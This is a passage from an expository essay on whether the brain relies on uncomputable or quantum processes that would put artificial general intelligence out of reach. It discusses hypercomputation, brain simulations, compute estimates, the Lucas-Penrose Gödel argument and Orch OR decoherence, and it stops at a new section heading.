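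In theory, some analogue systems can compute things that no Turing machine can. In the 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag described neural networks that could do this if the strength of a connection were an arbitrary real number. The extra power comes from the number's endless digits, which can hold the answers to infinitely many questions. But a real synapse, the junction between two neurons, is made of a finite number of molecules that the cell constantly replaces, so any answers stored in the hundredth decimal place of its strength would be lost almost at once.

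### Chaos and typical behaviour

Noise limits what a brain can use, but tiny differences can still change what it does next. London and colleagues found that one extra impulse in a neuron leads to about 28 additional impulses in the cells it connects to. Such growth is characteristic of a chaotic system, in which two nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different results.

Chaos limits how far ahead a system can be predicted, but it doesn't make the system's equations uncomputable. Suppose a small disturbance in a brain doubled every tenth of a second. After three seconds, it would be about a billion times larger. Predicting the brain for three more seconds would therefore require measuring its starting state about a billion times more precisely, which means 30 more bits for every quantity. A computer could easily store the extra bits, but nobody could measure a brain that precisely.

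An emulation, like a weather model, can be realistic without predicting one exact future. It only needs to behave in ways the person might have behaved, about as often as the person would. A student who sits two equally difficult exams may score 81 on one and 78 on the other, with different mistakes in each, so an emulation of the student that scored 80 with its own set of mistakes could still be realistic. Deutsch requires even a perfect simulation to match only the probabilities of the results, not each individual result.

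London and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about the brain. If one stray impulse has such large effects, the cortex couldn't work reliably if it depended on the exact pattern of impulses. They inferred that it probably uses mainly the rate at which cells fire, which stray impulses affect much less. This sensitivity makes a brain's exact path unpredictable, but it is also a reason to think that the brain's abilities don't depend on that path.

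However, an emulation with slightly wrong equations might drift into patterns that no healthy brain produces, such as silence or a seizure, and chaos would not make that failure acceptable. Landgrebe and Smith separately object that nobody can obtain the right equations, and arguments about computability do not address that objection.

### Machines that would beat Turing's

A hypercomputer is a machine, real or imagined, that can compute things no Turing machine can. If brains were hypercomputers, no digital computer could do everything they do.

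The simplest design is a computer that completes each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes one second, it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find out whether a program ever stops, it writes down "0", runs the program, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program stops. After two seconds, the digit is correct whether or not the program stops. But after 60 halvings a step would last only about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, roughly the time light takes to cross an atom, whereas a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second.

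István Németi and colleagues proposed a version that relies on Einstein's theory of gravity. An ordinary computer stays on Earth and runs the program while an observer flies into a large rotating black hole. As the observer approaches the hole's edge, time on Earth seems to run faster and faster, without limit. The computer therefore has endless time to finish, and any signal it sends reaches the observer within a finite time. Németi's group claims that this conflicts with no accepted scientific principle, which Copeland and Shagrir call highly controversial. Even if the group is right, the scheme requires a black hole, so it does not describe how a brain works.

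Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards gave an example that looks closer to biology, because it uses only the equation for ordinary waves. They proved in 1981 that a wave can start in a state that a computer can describe and later reach one that a computer can't. Nobody knows whether nature could produce the starting state their proof requires.

Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, argues that proposed hypercomputers don't yet threaten a modest version of the thesis. For a process to count as computing something, he says, a finite observer must be able to use it to get the answers they want, and nobody has shown this for any proposed hypercomputer. This test suits the question about brains, because an uncomputable process in a neuron would matter to intelligence only if the person could use it.

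Human performance shows no obvious sign of an uncomputable process. A short program can test the even numbers from four upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach raised the question of whether such a number exists in 1742, and mathematicians spent more than 250 years on it without finding out whether the program would stop. A brain that could solve the halting problem would be able to tell. People might still have some weaker uncomputable ability, but anyone who thinks so would have to say what it is.

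### From worms to mice

No simulation of a real nervous system comes close to reproducing an animal's full range of behaviour. A simulation may fall short because it uses the wrong values, such as for the strength of a connection that nobody has measured, or because it omits a biological process that works by ordinary chemistry. It may also fall short because the brain does something that known physics doesn't allow for. Only the last explanation would suggest that computers can't reproduce what a brain does.

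Models of single cells show no sign of missing physics. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured the currents that flow through the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre, and in 1952 they published equations describing them. From these equations they calculated that an impulse should travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. The equations came from experiments on a stationary patch of membrane and weren't adjusted to match the measured speed, so the calculation was a real prediction.

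Whole animals are much harder to simulate. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Sceptics reasonably ask why, decades later, nobody has a complete simulation of the worm. In *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024), Zhao and colleagues linked detailed models of 136 of the neurons to a simulated body in simulated fluid. Their virtual worm swam in a zigzag towards food, much as real worms do. The model reproduces only this one of the worm's many behaviours, and it can't learn from experience as a real worm can.

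*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) provides a large part of the explanation. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in living worms one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. The results differed from what the wiring map predicted. Some neurons affected others to which they had no direct connection, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding tissue. In mutant worms that were bad at releasing these chemicals, many of the extra signals disappeared. The wiring map had left out this form of communication, but it works by ordinary chemistry, and a computer can simulate it once biologists have measured it.

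The fruit fly has a much larger brain, and in one respect modellers have had more success with it. For *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues built a model from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron is extremely simple. Its voltage *V* rises or falls as signals arrive and otherwise leaks back towards its resting value, following the rule

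τ d*V*/d*t* = *V*<sub>rest</sub> − *V* + input,

where τ sets how fast it leaks. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. All the neurons use the same settings, and they differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other cells.

When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The team confirmed further predictions by using light to activate neurons in living flies. The model also worked for the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae. Its success is surprising given how little detail it includes, and is some evidence that a model can leave out much of what happens inside a neuron for some purposes. But it also leaves out hunger, learning and neuropeptides, and its neurons don't fire unless stimulated. Its designers knew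 about these omissions, and adding the missing features would not require new physics.

Simulating neurons in the mammalian cortex may need more detail. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to imitate a computer simulation of one large neuron from a rat's cortex, predicting its output to the nearest millisecond. This took networks with five to eight layers. When the researchers removed one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. They had therefore traced most of the neuron's complexity to a known molecule. Because the networks imitated a simulation, the experiment couldn't have revealed any process that the simulation left out.

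The largest of these models is a mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues presented it in November 2025 in *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation*. The program represents each neuron as a branching tree of small compartments and calculates the ion flow and voltage in each compartment (Allen Institute, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain*). One second of simulated activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to a blog post by Liarokapis (2025), *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

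This simulation tested computing power more than neuroscience. The simulated cortex was in a resting state and had no body. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He thought simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain were now within reach, but said making them realistic would take much more experimental data. Nobody has measured the strengths of 26 billion synapses in a single mouse, so the modellers had to estimate them.

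Missing physics isn't needed to explain any of these failures, but the models don't rule it out. The models contain billions of unmeasured numbers, so a modeller can blame almost any error on bad data. The worm offers the best chance of a decisive test because it is small enough for biologists to measure nearly everything. If a model with accurate measurements of every cell, connection and chemical signal still kept failing in the same way, people would have reason to suspect that something more fundamental was missing.

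### How much computing power a brain is worth

The most thorough estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain is Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how many basic arithmetic operations a computer would need to perform each second to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He concluded that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent.

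One of his methods starts with the brain's parts. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ impulses reach synapses each second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to handle each impulse, it needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second in total. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much of what happens inside a cell matters.

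Another method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. The physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This limit doesn't translate exactly into arithmetic operations, and a badly designed simulation could waste far more than the brain uses. But the limit makes it unlikely that matching the brain's performance requires vastly more than 10²¹ operations a second.

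Copying a brain in detail takes more computation than matching what it can do. A network like the one Beniaguev and colleagues trained takes roughly 10¹⁰ operations to imitate one neuron for one second, so running one for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 10²¹ operations per second. Fugaku can perform about 4 × 10¹⁷. If the mouse simulation used the whole machine efficiently for the 32 seconds it needed to simulate one second of activity, that second took about 10¹⁹ operations. That is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central figure for matching a whole human brain, even though the simulated tissue had only about a ten-thousandth as many neurons.

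The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The mouse simulation tracks the voltage in every branch of every cell, whether or not it affects the mouse's behavior. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that good software could skip nearly all of that detail, but nobody has written such software. His figures also leave out memory and the time needed to move data between chips, which can slow a large simulation more than arithmetic does. A top-end AI chip from 2023 could do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so reaching 10²¹ would take about a million of them, counting arithmetic alone. That would be extremely expensive but wouldn't break any law of physics.

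## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose think that mathematicians give evidence of an uncomputable process whenever they do mathematics, although biologists have found no such process in a neuron. Their argument starts from two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If the argument works, human mathematical insight is something no computer can have.

### What Gödel proved

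A formal system is a list of starting assumptions, or axioms, together with rules for deriving new statements from them. The rules are so exact that a computer could check every step of a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In ordinary logic, any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system is useless as a guide to what is true.

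Gödel found a way to write statements about a system's proofs as statements about whole numbers. For any system F that contains basic arithmetic, he constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". Suppose F did prove G. Checking that proof takes only simple arithmetic, which F contains, so F would also prove that a proof of G exists. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true, because G means only that F can't prove it.

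Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph can be carried out within F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G is true". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent F can't do. A machine can therefore follow Gödel's reasoning as well as a person can, but if it is consistent, it can't prove the one premise it needs to conclude that G is true.

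### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's work proves minds are not machines. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. A machine has a limited number of parts, so it has a definite set of starting assumptions and kinds of operation.
2. Somebody could write these down as axioms and rules, so everything the machine can assert about arithmetic is a theorem of some formal system.
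3. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't prove.
4. A person can see that the sentence is true.
5. The machine therefore can't do everything the person can, and is not an adequate model of the person's mind.

The first three steps are sound mathematics, given what Lucas means by a machine. The fourth is a claim about people, and Gödel's theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem implies only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent, so to know that the sentence is true, the person has to know that the machine is consistent.

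Lucas compares the dispute to a game. His opponent specifies a machine, and Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. The opponent may add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but this produces a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever must follow some finite rule, and it will have a further Gödel sentence that the rule doesn't supply.

Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all of them at once. Lucas answered that if his mind is a machine, it is one particular machine, and he only has to outdo that one. He is right about the logic, but he then has to find the Gödel sentence of a system that supposedly describes everything he can do, and he has to know that this system is consistent. That is harder than finding the Gödel sentence of a simple textbook system.

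### Whether people are consistent

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be machines, but inconsistent ones. An inconsistent system can prove its own Gödel sentence, along with everything else, so Lucas couldn't point to a statement that such a machine was unable to prove. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, not "set policies". People who notice that they have contradicted themselves usually withdraw one of the statements, and they aren't willing to assert just anything.

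This is a good reply to the idea that people are thoroughly inconsistent, but it doesn't rule out a contradiction that nobody has noticed. Lucas admitted that early set theory, which had looked like common sense, turned out to contain one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* adds that a machine might use a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement.

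Putnam also objected that people may be consistent but unable to establish it, a more modest claim that is harder to answer. If a human mind is a formal system, Gödel's second theorem would lead us to expect this inability. Lucas replied that a mind can argue informally for its own consistency, from outside any particular system, and that people have to assume they are consistent to think at all. But people's need to assume this doesn't make it true. Engineers could also build a machine that relied on its own results without having proved them consistent, much as people do.

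### Whether people could recognise their own system

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that nobody can construct a system's Gödel sentence without understanding the system well. A system that captured all of a person's mathematical ability might be too complicated for any person to understand. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him. They might help him write the sentence down, but he would still need a reason to believe the system was consistent.

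Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, thought Lucas's argument looked like a "logical conjuring-trick", and offered a sentence that limits Lucas in the way a Gödel sentence limits a machine: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it may well be true, and other people can say so without difficulty. It would be odd to conclude from this that their minds are of a different kind from his.

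Critics had written similar sentences about Penrose, and he objected that these were too much like the paradox "This sentence is false" (Penrose 1996). His objection has some merit, because Gödel's sentence is about whole numbers and doesn't mention anybody's beliefs or assertions.

An example from ordinary arithmetic avoids the complaint. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from four upwards is the sum of two primes. If we add it to Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom, the resulting system is consistent if and only if the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, some even number is not the sum of two primes, and we can prove this in Peano arithmetic by checking every pair of smaller primes, so the new system contradicts itself. If the conjecture is true, all the system's axioms are true, so it can't contradict itself.

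A mathematician and a computer running this system can both prove that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. If it is consistent, the computer can't go on to prove the sentence itself. The mathematician can't yet tell whether the sentence is true either, because the answer depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has settled. Looking at the system from outside doesn't help the mathematician, even though the system is only one line longer than a textbook one.

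Recent accounts of the argument sometimes omit this difficulty. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies the argument as an objection that would make digital consciousness strictly impossible, without taking a side. It summarises the argument as the claim that insightful people can intuit the consistency of many formal systems. People can do this for many systems, but the argument works only if they can do it for whichever system describes their own reasoning.

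### Penrose's first version

Penrose made a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's work on the halting problem, and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The argument starts with a numbered list of all programs that take one whole number as input. A procedure, A, is given a program's number and an input, and stops only when it has established that the program will run for ever on that input. If the same number is always used for both, A is itself a program with one input, so it is on the list, at some number *k*.

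When A is given the pair (*k*, *k*), it is in effect checking whether its own current run will go on for ever. If A stopped, it would have concluded that this run never stops, which would be false. So if A makes no mistakes, the run never stops, and A never reaches that conclusion. But a person who knows that A makes no mistakes can work out that the run never stops.

Penrose concluded that human mathematicians do not decide what is true by using a "knowably sound algorithm". An algorithm is sound if everything it establishes is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts Penrose's conclusion but thinks it is no threat to AI, because people might be using a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. They couldn't discover by introspection which algorithm it was. Neuroscientists might discover it by studying brains, but they would then be using information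 from outside the algorithm, so no contradiction would follow.

Penrose tried to close this gap by arguing that people would recognise the algorithm as sound if they saw it. Its axioms would be obviously true and its rules obviously valid, since mathematicians don't rely on rules they find dubious. Chalmers replies that a program simulating a whole brain would look nothing like a tidy list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such program into an equivalent list, but the rules might be as complicated as the program itself, and nobody could then tell by reading them whether they ever led to a false statement.

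In 1996 Penrose said he had meant only to show that such an algorithm was far-fetched, not impossible. It would have to correctly answer questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and getting these right did not help our ancestors survive. He thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics. That seems plausible, but a general ability to understand could be computable too. Penrose says it isn't, and his reason is the Gödel argument itself, so the point about evolution adds little independent support.

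Penrose also argued that even if a robot mathematician were too complicated to understand, its makers would know the procedures they had used to build and train it, and could work out a formal system from those. But they could know how the robot learned mathematics without knowing that it never makes a mistake. Penrose's argument requires the robot to affirm its own soundness, which is the premise in dispute.

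### Penrose's second version

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which Chalmers thought most critics had missed. It doesn't require anyone to inspect a system and see that it is sound.

A mathematician supposes that some formal system F captures all her mathematical reasoning. She trusts her reasoning, so if the supposition is right, F is sound. Then F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true. She inferred this from the supposition that she is F, and F′ should prove everything she can infer from that supposition. But by Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence. She concludes that she isn't F, and she could repeat the reasoning for any other formal system.

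Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this, but came to think that the problem is her certainty that her own reasoning is sound. Drawing on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's critics, he showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction even without assuming that she is a computer. She might, for example, consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". She reasons that if she believed it, it would be false, and she is certain that she believes nothing false. So she concludes that she doesn't believe it, and therefore that it is true. But now she does believe it, so it is false.

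A mind that worked in some uncomputable way would run into the same contradiction. Chalmers therefore argues that the contradiction in Penrose's argument is a reason to give up the claim that the mathematician knows for certain that she is sound, and is no evidence that she isn't a computer.

Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if her certainty covers only statements that a particular program never stops. "I do not believe this sentence" isn't such a statement. He described an imaginary, uncomputable reasoner that correctly answers every question about whether a program stops and can trust itself without paradox.

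This fairly answers the charge that complete self-trust is always contradictory. But it shows only that an uncomputable mind could know itself to be sound in this limited sense, whereas Penrose needs human mathematicians to actually have such knowledge. A computer could be right about every statement of this kind it ever made without being able to prove that it always would be. People who are very confident in their own mathematics, for good reasons but without proof, could be in the same position.

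### Mathematicians' mistakes

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Eleven years later Percy Heawood showed that the proof was wrong. The computer scientist Drew McDermott cited this case against Penrose, arguing that a community that accepts a false proof for a decade is not a sound system.

Penrose answers that such errors are correctable, and that he is concerned with what mathematicians can grasp in principle. He concedes that it may seem "not unreasonable" that real mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they strive for isn't, but he finds it hard to explain how a computer could strive for a standard beyond computation. However, programs can approach standards they never fully meet. A program could start by labelling every program on a list as running for ever, then correct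 the label of any that stopped. Given long enough, its labels would be right for any finite list, although it could never determine when it had made the last correction.

In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) lists several technical errors in the logic of Penrose's book, but thinks correcting them would leave Penrose's main case unchanged. Like Penrose, he finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he says the Gödel argument does nothing to strengthen that view for him. He is more impressed by how mathematicians find proofs, through insight and inspired guesswork rather than by listing every possible proof until the right one turns up. Mathematicians do work this way, but computers don't have to list every possible proof either.

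### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". A diophantine problem asks whether an equation such as *x*² + *y*² = *z*² has whole-number solutions. If a problem were absolutely unsolvable, no human could ever settle it by any proof.

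This "either/or" follows from Gödel's theorem. If a machine made no mistakes and could prove exactly the mathematics that people can in principle prove, it would have a Gödel sentence that it couldn't prove, so people couldn't prove it either. Logicians know how to turn that sentence into a question about whole-number equations. The theorem doesn't settle which half of the "either/or" is true. Penrose reports that Gödel couldn't rule out a machine that matched human mathematical understanding but that people could never prove to be sound, even if they came across it by experiment.

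Lucas later argued that Gödel thought no mathematical problem was beyond human reason, which would make Gödel an early believer in the Lucas-Penrose conclusion. But Gödel's theorem doesn't support this additional belief about human beings. The logician George Boolos doubted that even the cautious version was clear, because nobody has explained exactly what it means for a mind to be a Turing machine.

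### What would follow for AGI

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right that for every computer there is some mathematical truth that people can see and it can't prove, AGI in the performance sense would still be possible. It only has to match well-educated adults, who can't recognise the Gödel sentence of an immensely complicated system either. In 1969 the philosopher David Coder pointed out that many people can't understand Gödel's theorem at all. Lucas replied that those people aren't machines either, though this is less obvious in their case. Whether or not he was right, they are generally intelligent, so general intelligence doesn't seem to depend on the ability his argument is about.

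The mathematics that people need for other purposes doesn't seem to require it either. Feferman reports that all the mathematics used in science can apparently be carried out in a formal system whose consistency follows from that of Peano arithmetic. A computer might still be bad at finding the proofs, but not because of Gödel's theorem.

For any finite set of tasks that people can pass, some computer program could in principle pass it too. A person produces only a finite number of words in a lifetime, so a program could produce the same ones, as the philosopher David Boyer argued in 1983. Penrose attributes a similar argument to the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Penrose replies that a stored table of answers to every possible question would be absurdly large, and that whoever filled it in would already need to understand the subject. He is right that this is no way to build an intelligent machine,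 but a program that passes the tasks is still possible in principle. The difficulty for AGI is finding one, and Gödel's theorem is not about that.

Lucas accepted much of this. He wrote that engineers could build a machine to imitate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, but that no single machine could imitate all of it. He also allowed that a very complicated system of "valves and relays" might one day answer its Gödel question correctly. He would then say that its makers had created a mind and that it wasn't really a machine, but it would still be an AGI by the definition used here.

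The argument has little influence on recent claims that AGI is out of reach. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) maintains that the architecture of present neural networks prevents them from becoming AGI at any size, and argues against the Gödelian argument in an appendix.

The Gödel argument is also Penrose's main reason for expecting an uncomputable process in the brain, which he places in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The argument's failure removes that reason, but it doesn't show that brains have no such process.

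## Quantum effects in the brain

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have a detailed theory of where in the brain an uncomputable process might occur and how it would affect thought. Physicists and biologists can test parts of this theory whether or not they accept the Gödel argument. Other scientists have proposed quantum processes in the brain that involve nothing uncomputable, and people sometimes cite evidence for one kind of proposal in support of another.

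### Five claims about a quantum brain

Somebody who says that the brain relies on quantum mechanics could mean any of five things, and they have very different consequences for AGI.

| Claim | Would it rule out AGI on a digital computer? | Would it rule out AGI on any device? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum effects occur in neurons | No | No |
| Quantum effects change the signals neurons send | No, because a model can include them | No |
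| The brain uses quantum effects to compute | Not by itself | No |
| No ordinary computer could do that computation in practice | Yes, in practice, if intelligence needs it | No, because a quantum computer might do it |
| The brain uses an uncomputable process | Yes, even in principle, if intelligence needs it | Only if no built device could use the same process |

Quantum effects occur in neurons, as in any object, because quantum mechanics governs how atoms bond. They can also change signals. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński note in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that the retina responds to individual photons. A model of the eye can simply treat each photon's arrival as a random event.

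To compute with quantum effects, a brain would have to keep parts of itself in a superposition, a combination of two or more states, long enough to process information. If the brain relied on hundreds of entangled parts and there was no shortcut for simulating them, AGI might need a quantum computer. People show little sign of having a quantum computer's abilities. For instance, they are terrible at finding the prime factors of large numbers, which quantum computers should be very good at.

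Only an uncomputable process would put AGI out of reach of every digital computer, however powerful. Campero and colleagues, in their list of objections to digital consciousness, distinguish the objection that consciousness requires a non-computable ability from the objection that it requires quantum properties. Known quantum mechanics is computable, so finding another quantum effect in neurons would not be evidence of an uncomputable process.

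### How Orch OR is supposed to work

Hameroff and Penrose call their theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. It starts from a puzzle in physics. An object can be in a superposition of two places, but anyone who measures its position finds it in only one of them, and physicists disagree about why. Penrose thinks gravity makes a superposition collapse, even without a measurement, once it involves enough mass.

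His reasoning comes from Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time. An object in two places at once would curve space and time in two different ways at once. Penrose argues that this combination is unstable and lasts for about

τ = *ħ*/*E*<sub>G</sub>,

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *E*<sub>G</sub> is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The physicist Lajos Diósi reached the same formula by a different route. As Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, write it, the energy is

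*E*<sub>G</sub> = (*G*/2) ∬ δρ(**r**) δρ(**r′**) / |**r** − **r′**| d³**r** d³**r′**,

where *G* is the gravitational constant and δρ is the difference in density at each point. More mass gives a larger energy and a faster collapse. By this formula, a single electron could stay in a superposition for longer than the age of the universe, while a cat's superposition would end almost at once.

Orch OR applies the formula to microtubules, which are about 25 nanometres wide and help cells to keep their shape and move materials around. Their walls consist of a protein called tubulin, arranged in 13 columns. The theory has five steps:

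1. A tubulin molecule can switch between shapes, under the control of electrons inside it, and it enters a superposition of two shapes.
2. Many tubulins become entangled and perform a quantum computation, while a gel made of another protein, actin, shields them from their surroundings.
3. The atomic nuclei in a tubulin are in slightly different places in the two shapes, so the gravitational energy grows as more tubulins join in.
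4. After a time *ħ*/*E*<sub>G</sub> the superposition collapses into a single pattern of shapes, and this collapse is a moment of conscious experience.
5. The gel turns to liquid, and the pattern influences how the neurons fire.

McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, explains how Hameroff and Penrose estimated the number of neurons needed for a collapse. They took the collapse time to be 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves that repeat 40 times a second and seem to accompany consciousness. Dividing *ħ* by 25 milliseconds gives an energy of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. Assuming that each nucleus moves by about its own radius, they calculated that reaching this energy takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. A neuron contains about 10⁹ tubulins, so 20,000 neurons would be enough if one tubulin in a thousand took part.

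According to Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Hameroff and Penrose began in 2014 to propose much shorter superpositions, lasting for example a ten-millionth of a second (10⁻⁷ seconds), after a group led by Anirban Bandyopadhyay reported that microtubules vibrate at high frequencies. A superposition this short needs about 10¹⁵ tubulins, as many as there are in a million whole neurons. Visual scenes and brain waves change far more slowly, so Hameroff and Penrose suggest that vibrations of slightly different frequencies interfere to produce slow beats, as two nearly identical musical notes do.

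Standard quantum mechanics treats the result of a superposition's collapse as random, but Penrose supposes that something uncomputable helps to determine it. His formula gives only the time a superposition lasts, which a computer can calculate, and includes no uncomputable influence. Diósi has written a full equation for collapse caused by gravity in which the results are random, and a computer could simulate that as well. So an experiment could confirm that gravity causes collapse without supporting the part of Orch OR that counts against digital AGI.

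### How long a superposition could last

Orch OR needs superpositions to last until gravity ends them. Superpositions of large objects usually end much sooner through decoherence, which happens when an object's surroundings interact with it and carry away information about its position. A single collision with a water molecule can be enough to cause decoherence.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly a quantum superposition would break down in a brain. About a million sodium ions enter a neuron when it fires, so if the neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, each of those ions would be both inside and outside the cell. Collisions with other ions or with water would destroy the superposition within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

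For a microtubule, Tegmark imagined a kink, a moving change in electrical polarisation, that was in two places at once. He considered only the pull of the nearest ion outside the microtubule, which gives a decoherence time of roughly

τ ≈ 4πε₀*a*³√(*mkT*) / (*Nq*²*s*).

Here *a* is the distance to the ion, *m* is the ion's mass, *q* is its charge and *T* is the temperature. *N* is the number of charges in the superposition, *s* is the distance between the kink's two positions, ε₀ is the electric constant and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The result was about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Brain activity takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer.

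Hagan and colleagues replied that no version of Orch OR contains such a kink. The theory's superposition is between two shapes of a protein. They took the distance *s* to be about the size of an atomic nucleus, instead of the 24 nanometres Tegmark had assumed, and this change alone lengthens the decoherence time by a factor of about ten million. They also treated tubulin as an electric dipole, with separated positive and negative charge, and allowed for the way the surrounding fluid weakens electrical forces. Their corrected time was 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argued that actin gel and ordered layers of water could keep ions ten times further away, which would extend the time to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second.

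Hagan and colleagues were right that Tegmark had not analysed their model, but their own estimate of the decoherence time has a weakness. They say that tubulin's mass moves by roughly 0.2 nanometres when the molecule changes shape, or about a tenth of the radius of half the molecule. That is around 100,000 times the distance they use to calculate decoherence. If the larger distance belongs in the formula, their estimate falls to a billionth of a second or less.

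Hagan and colleagues also use the dipole of a single tubulin molecule, whereas Orch OR needs billions of them to share one superposition. Tegmark divided his estimate of how long a superposition in a neuron would last by the number of ions involved, because disturbing any one of them spoils the whole superposition. The same should apply to entangled tubulins unless something protects them extremely well. Hagan and colleagues suggest that energy from the cell could maintain the superposition, much as a power supply maintains the orderly light of a laser, and that the spiral arrangement of tubulins could help to correct errors. They don't support either suggestion with a calculation for billions of molecules.

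They also objected that Tegmark's formula predicts shorter-lived superpositions as the temperature falls, whereas in laboratories cooling makes them last longer. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a later critique, argues that this objection relies on the wrong range of temperatures. A formula for ions at body temperature can fail near absolute zero and still be roughly right for a brain.

Recent estimates still disagree. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) estimates that superpositions in microtubules last 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, which puts Tegmark's figure at the top of the range. *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) upholds his result for neurons. It finds that superpositions in microtubules could last longer if the surroundings keep a trace of past interactions for much longer than ordinary water does, but it doesn't claim that any brain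 function depends on these superpositions.

Ma and Wang consider a decoherence time of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ seconds reasonable, partly because experiments have found that energy from light persists in microtubules for about 10⁻⁸ seconds. However, a molecule can keep the energy from light long after any superposition has gone, so the time measured in these experiments is not necessarily a decoherence time.

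Tegmark added that even a well-protected quantum process would decohere as soon as it exchanged information with neurons. This is a problem for theories in which a superposition must continue alongside ordinary neural activity, but less so for Orch OR, in which the microtubules finish their computation before passing on the result, much as a quantum computer does.

### Tests of gravitational collapse

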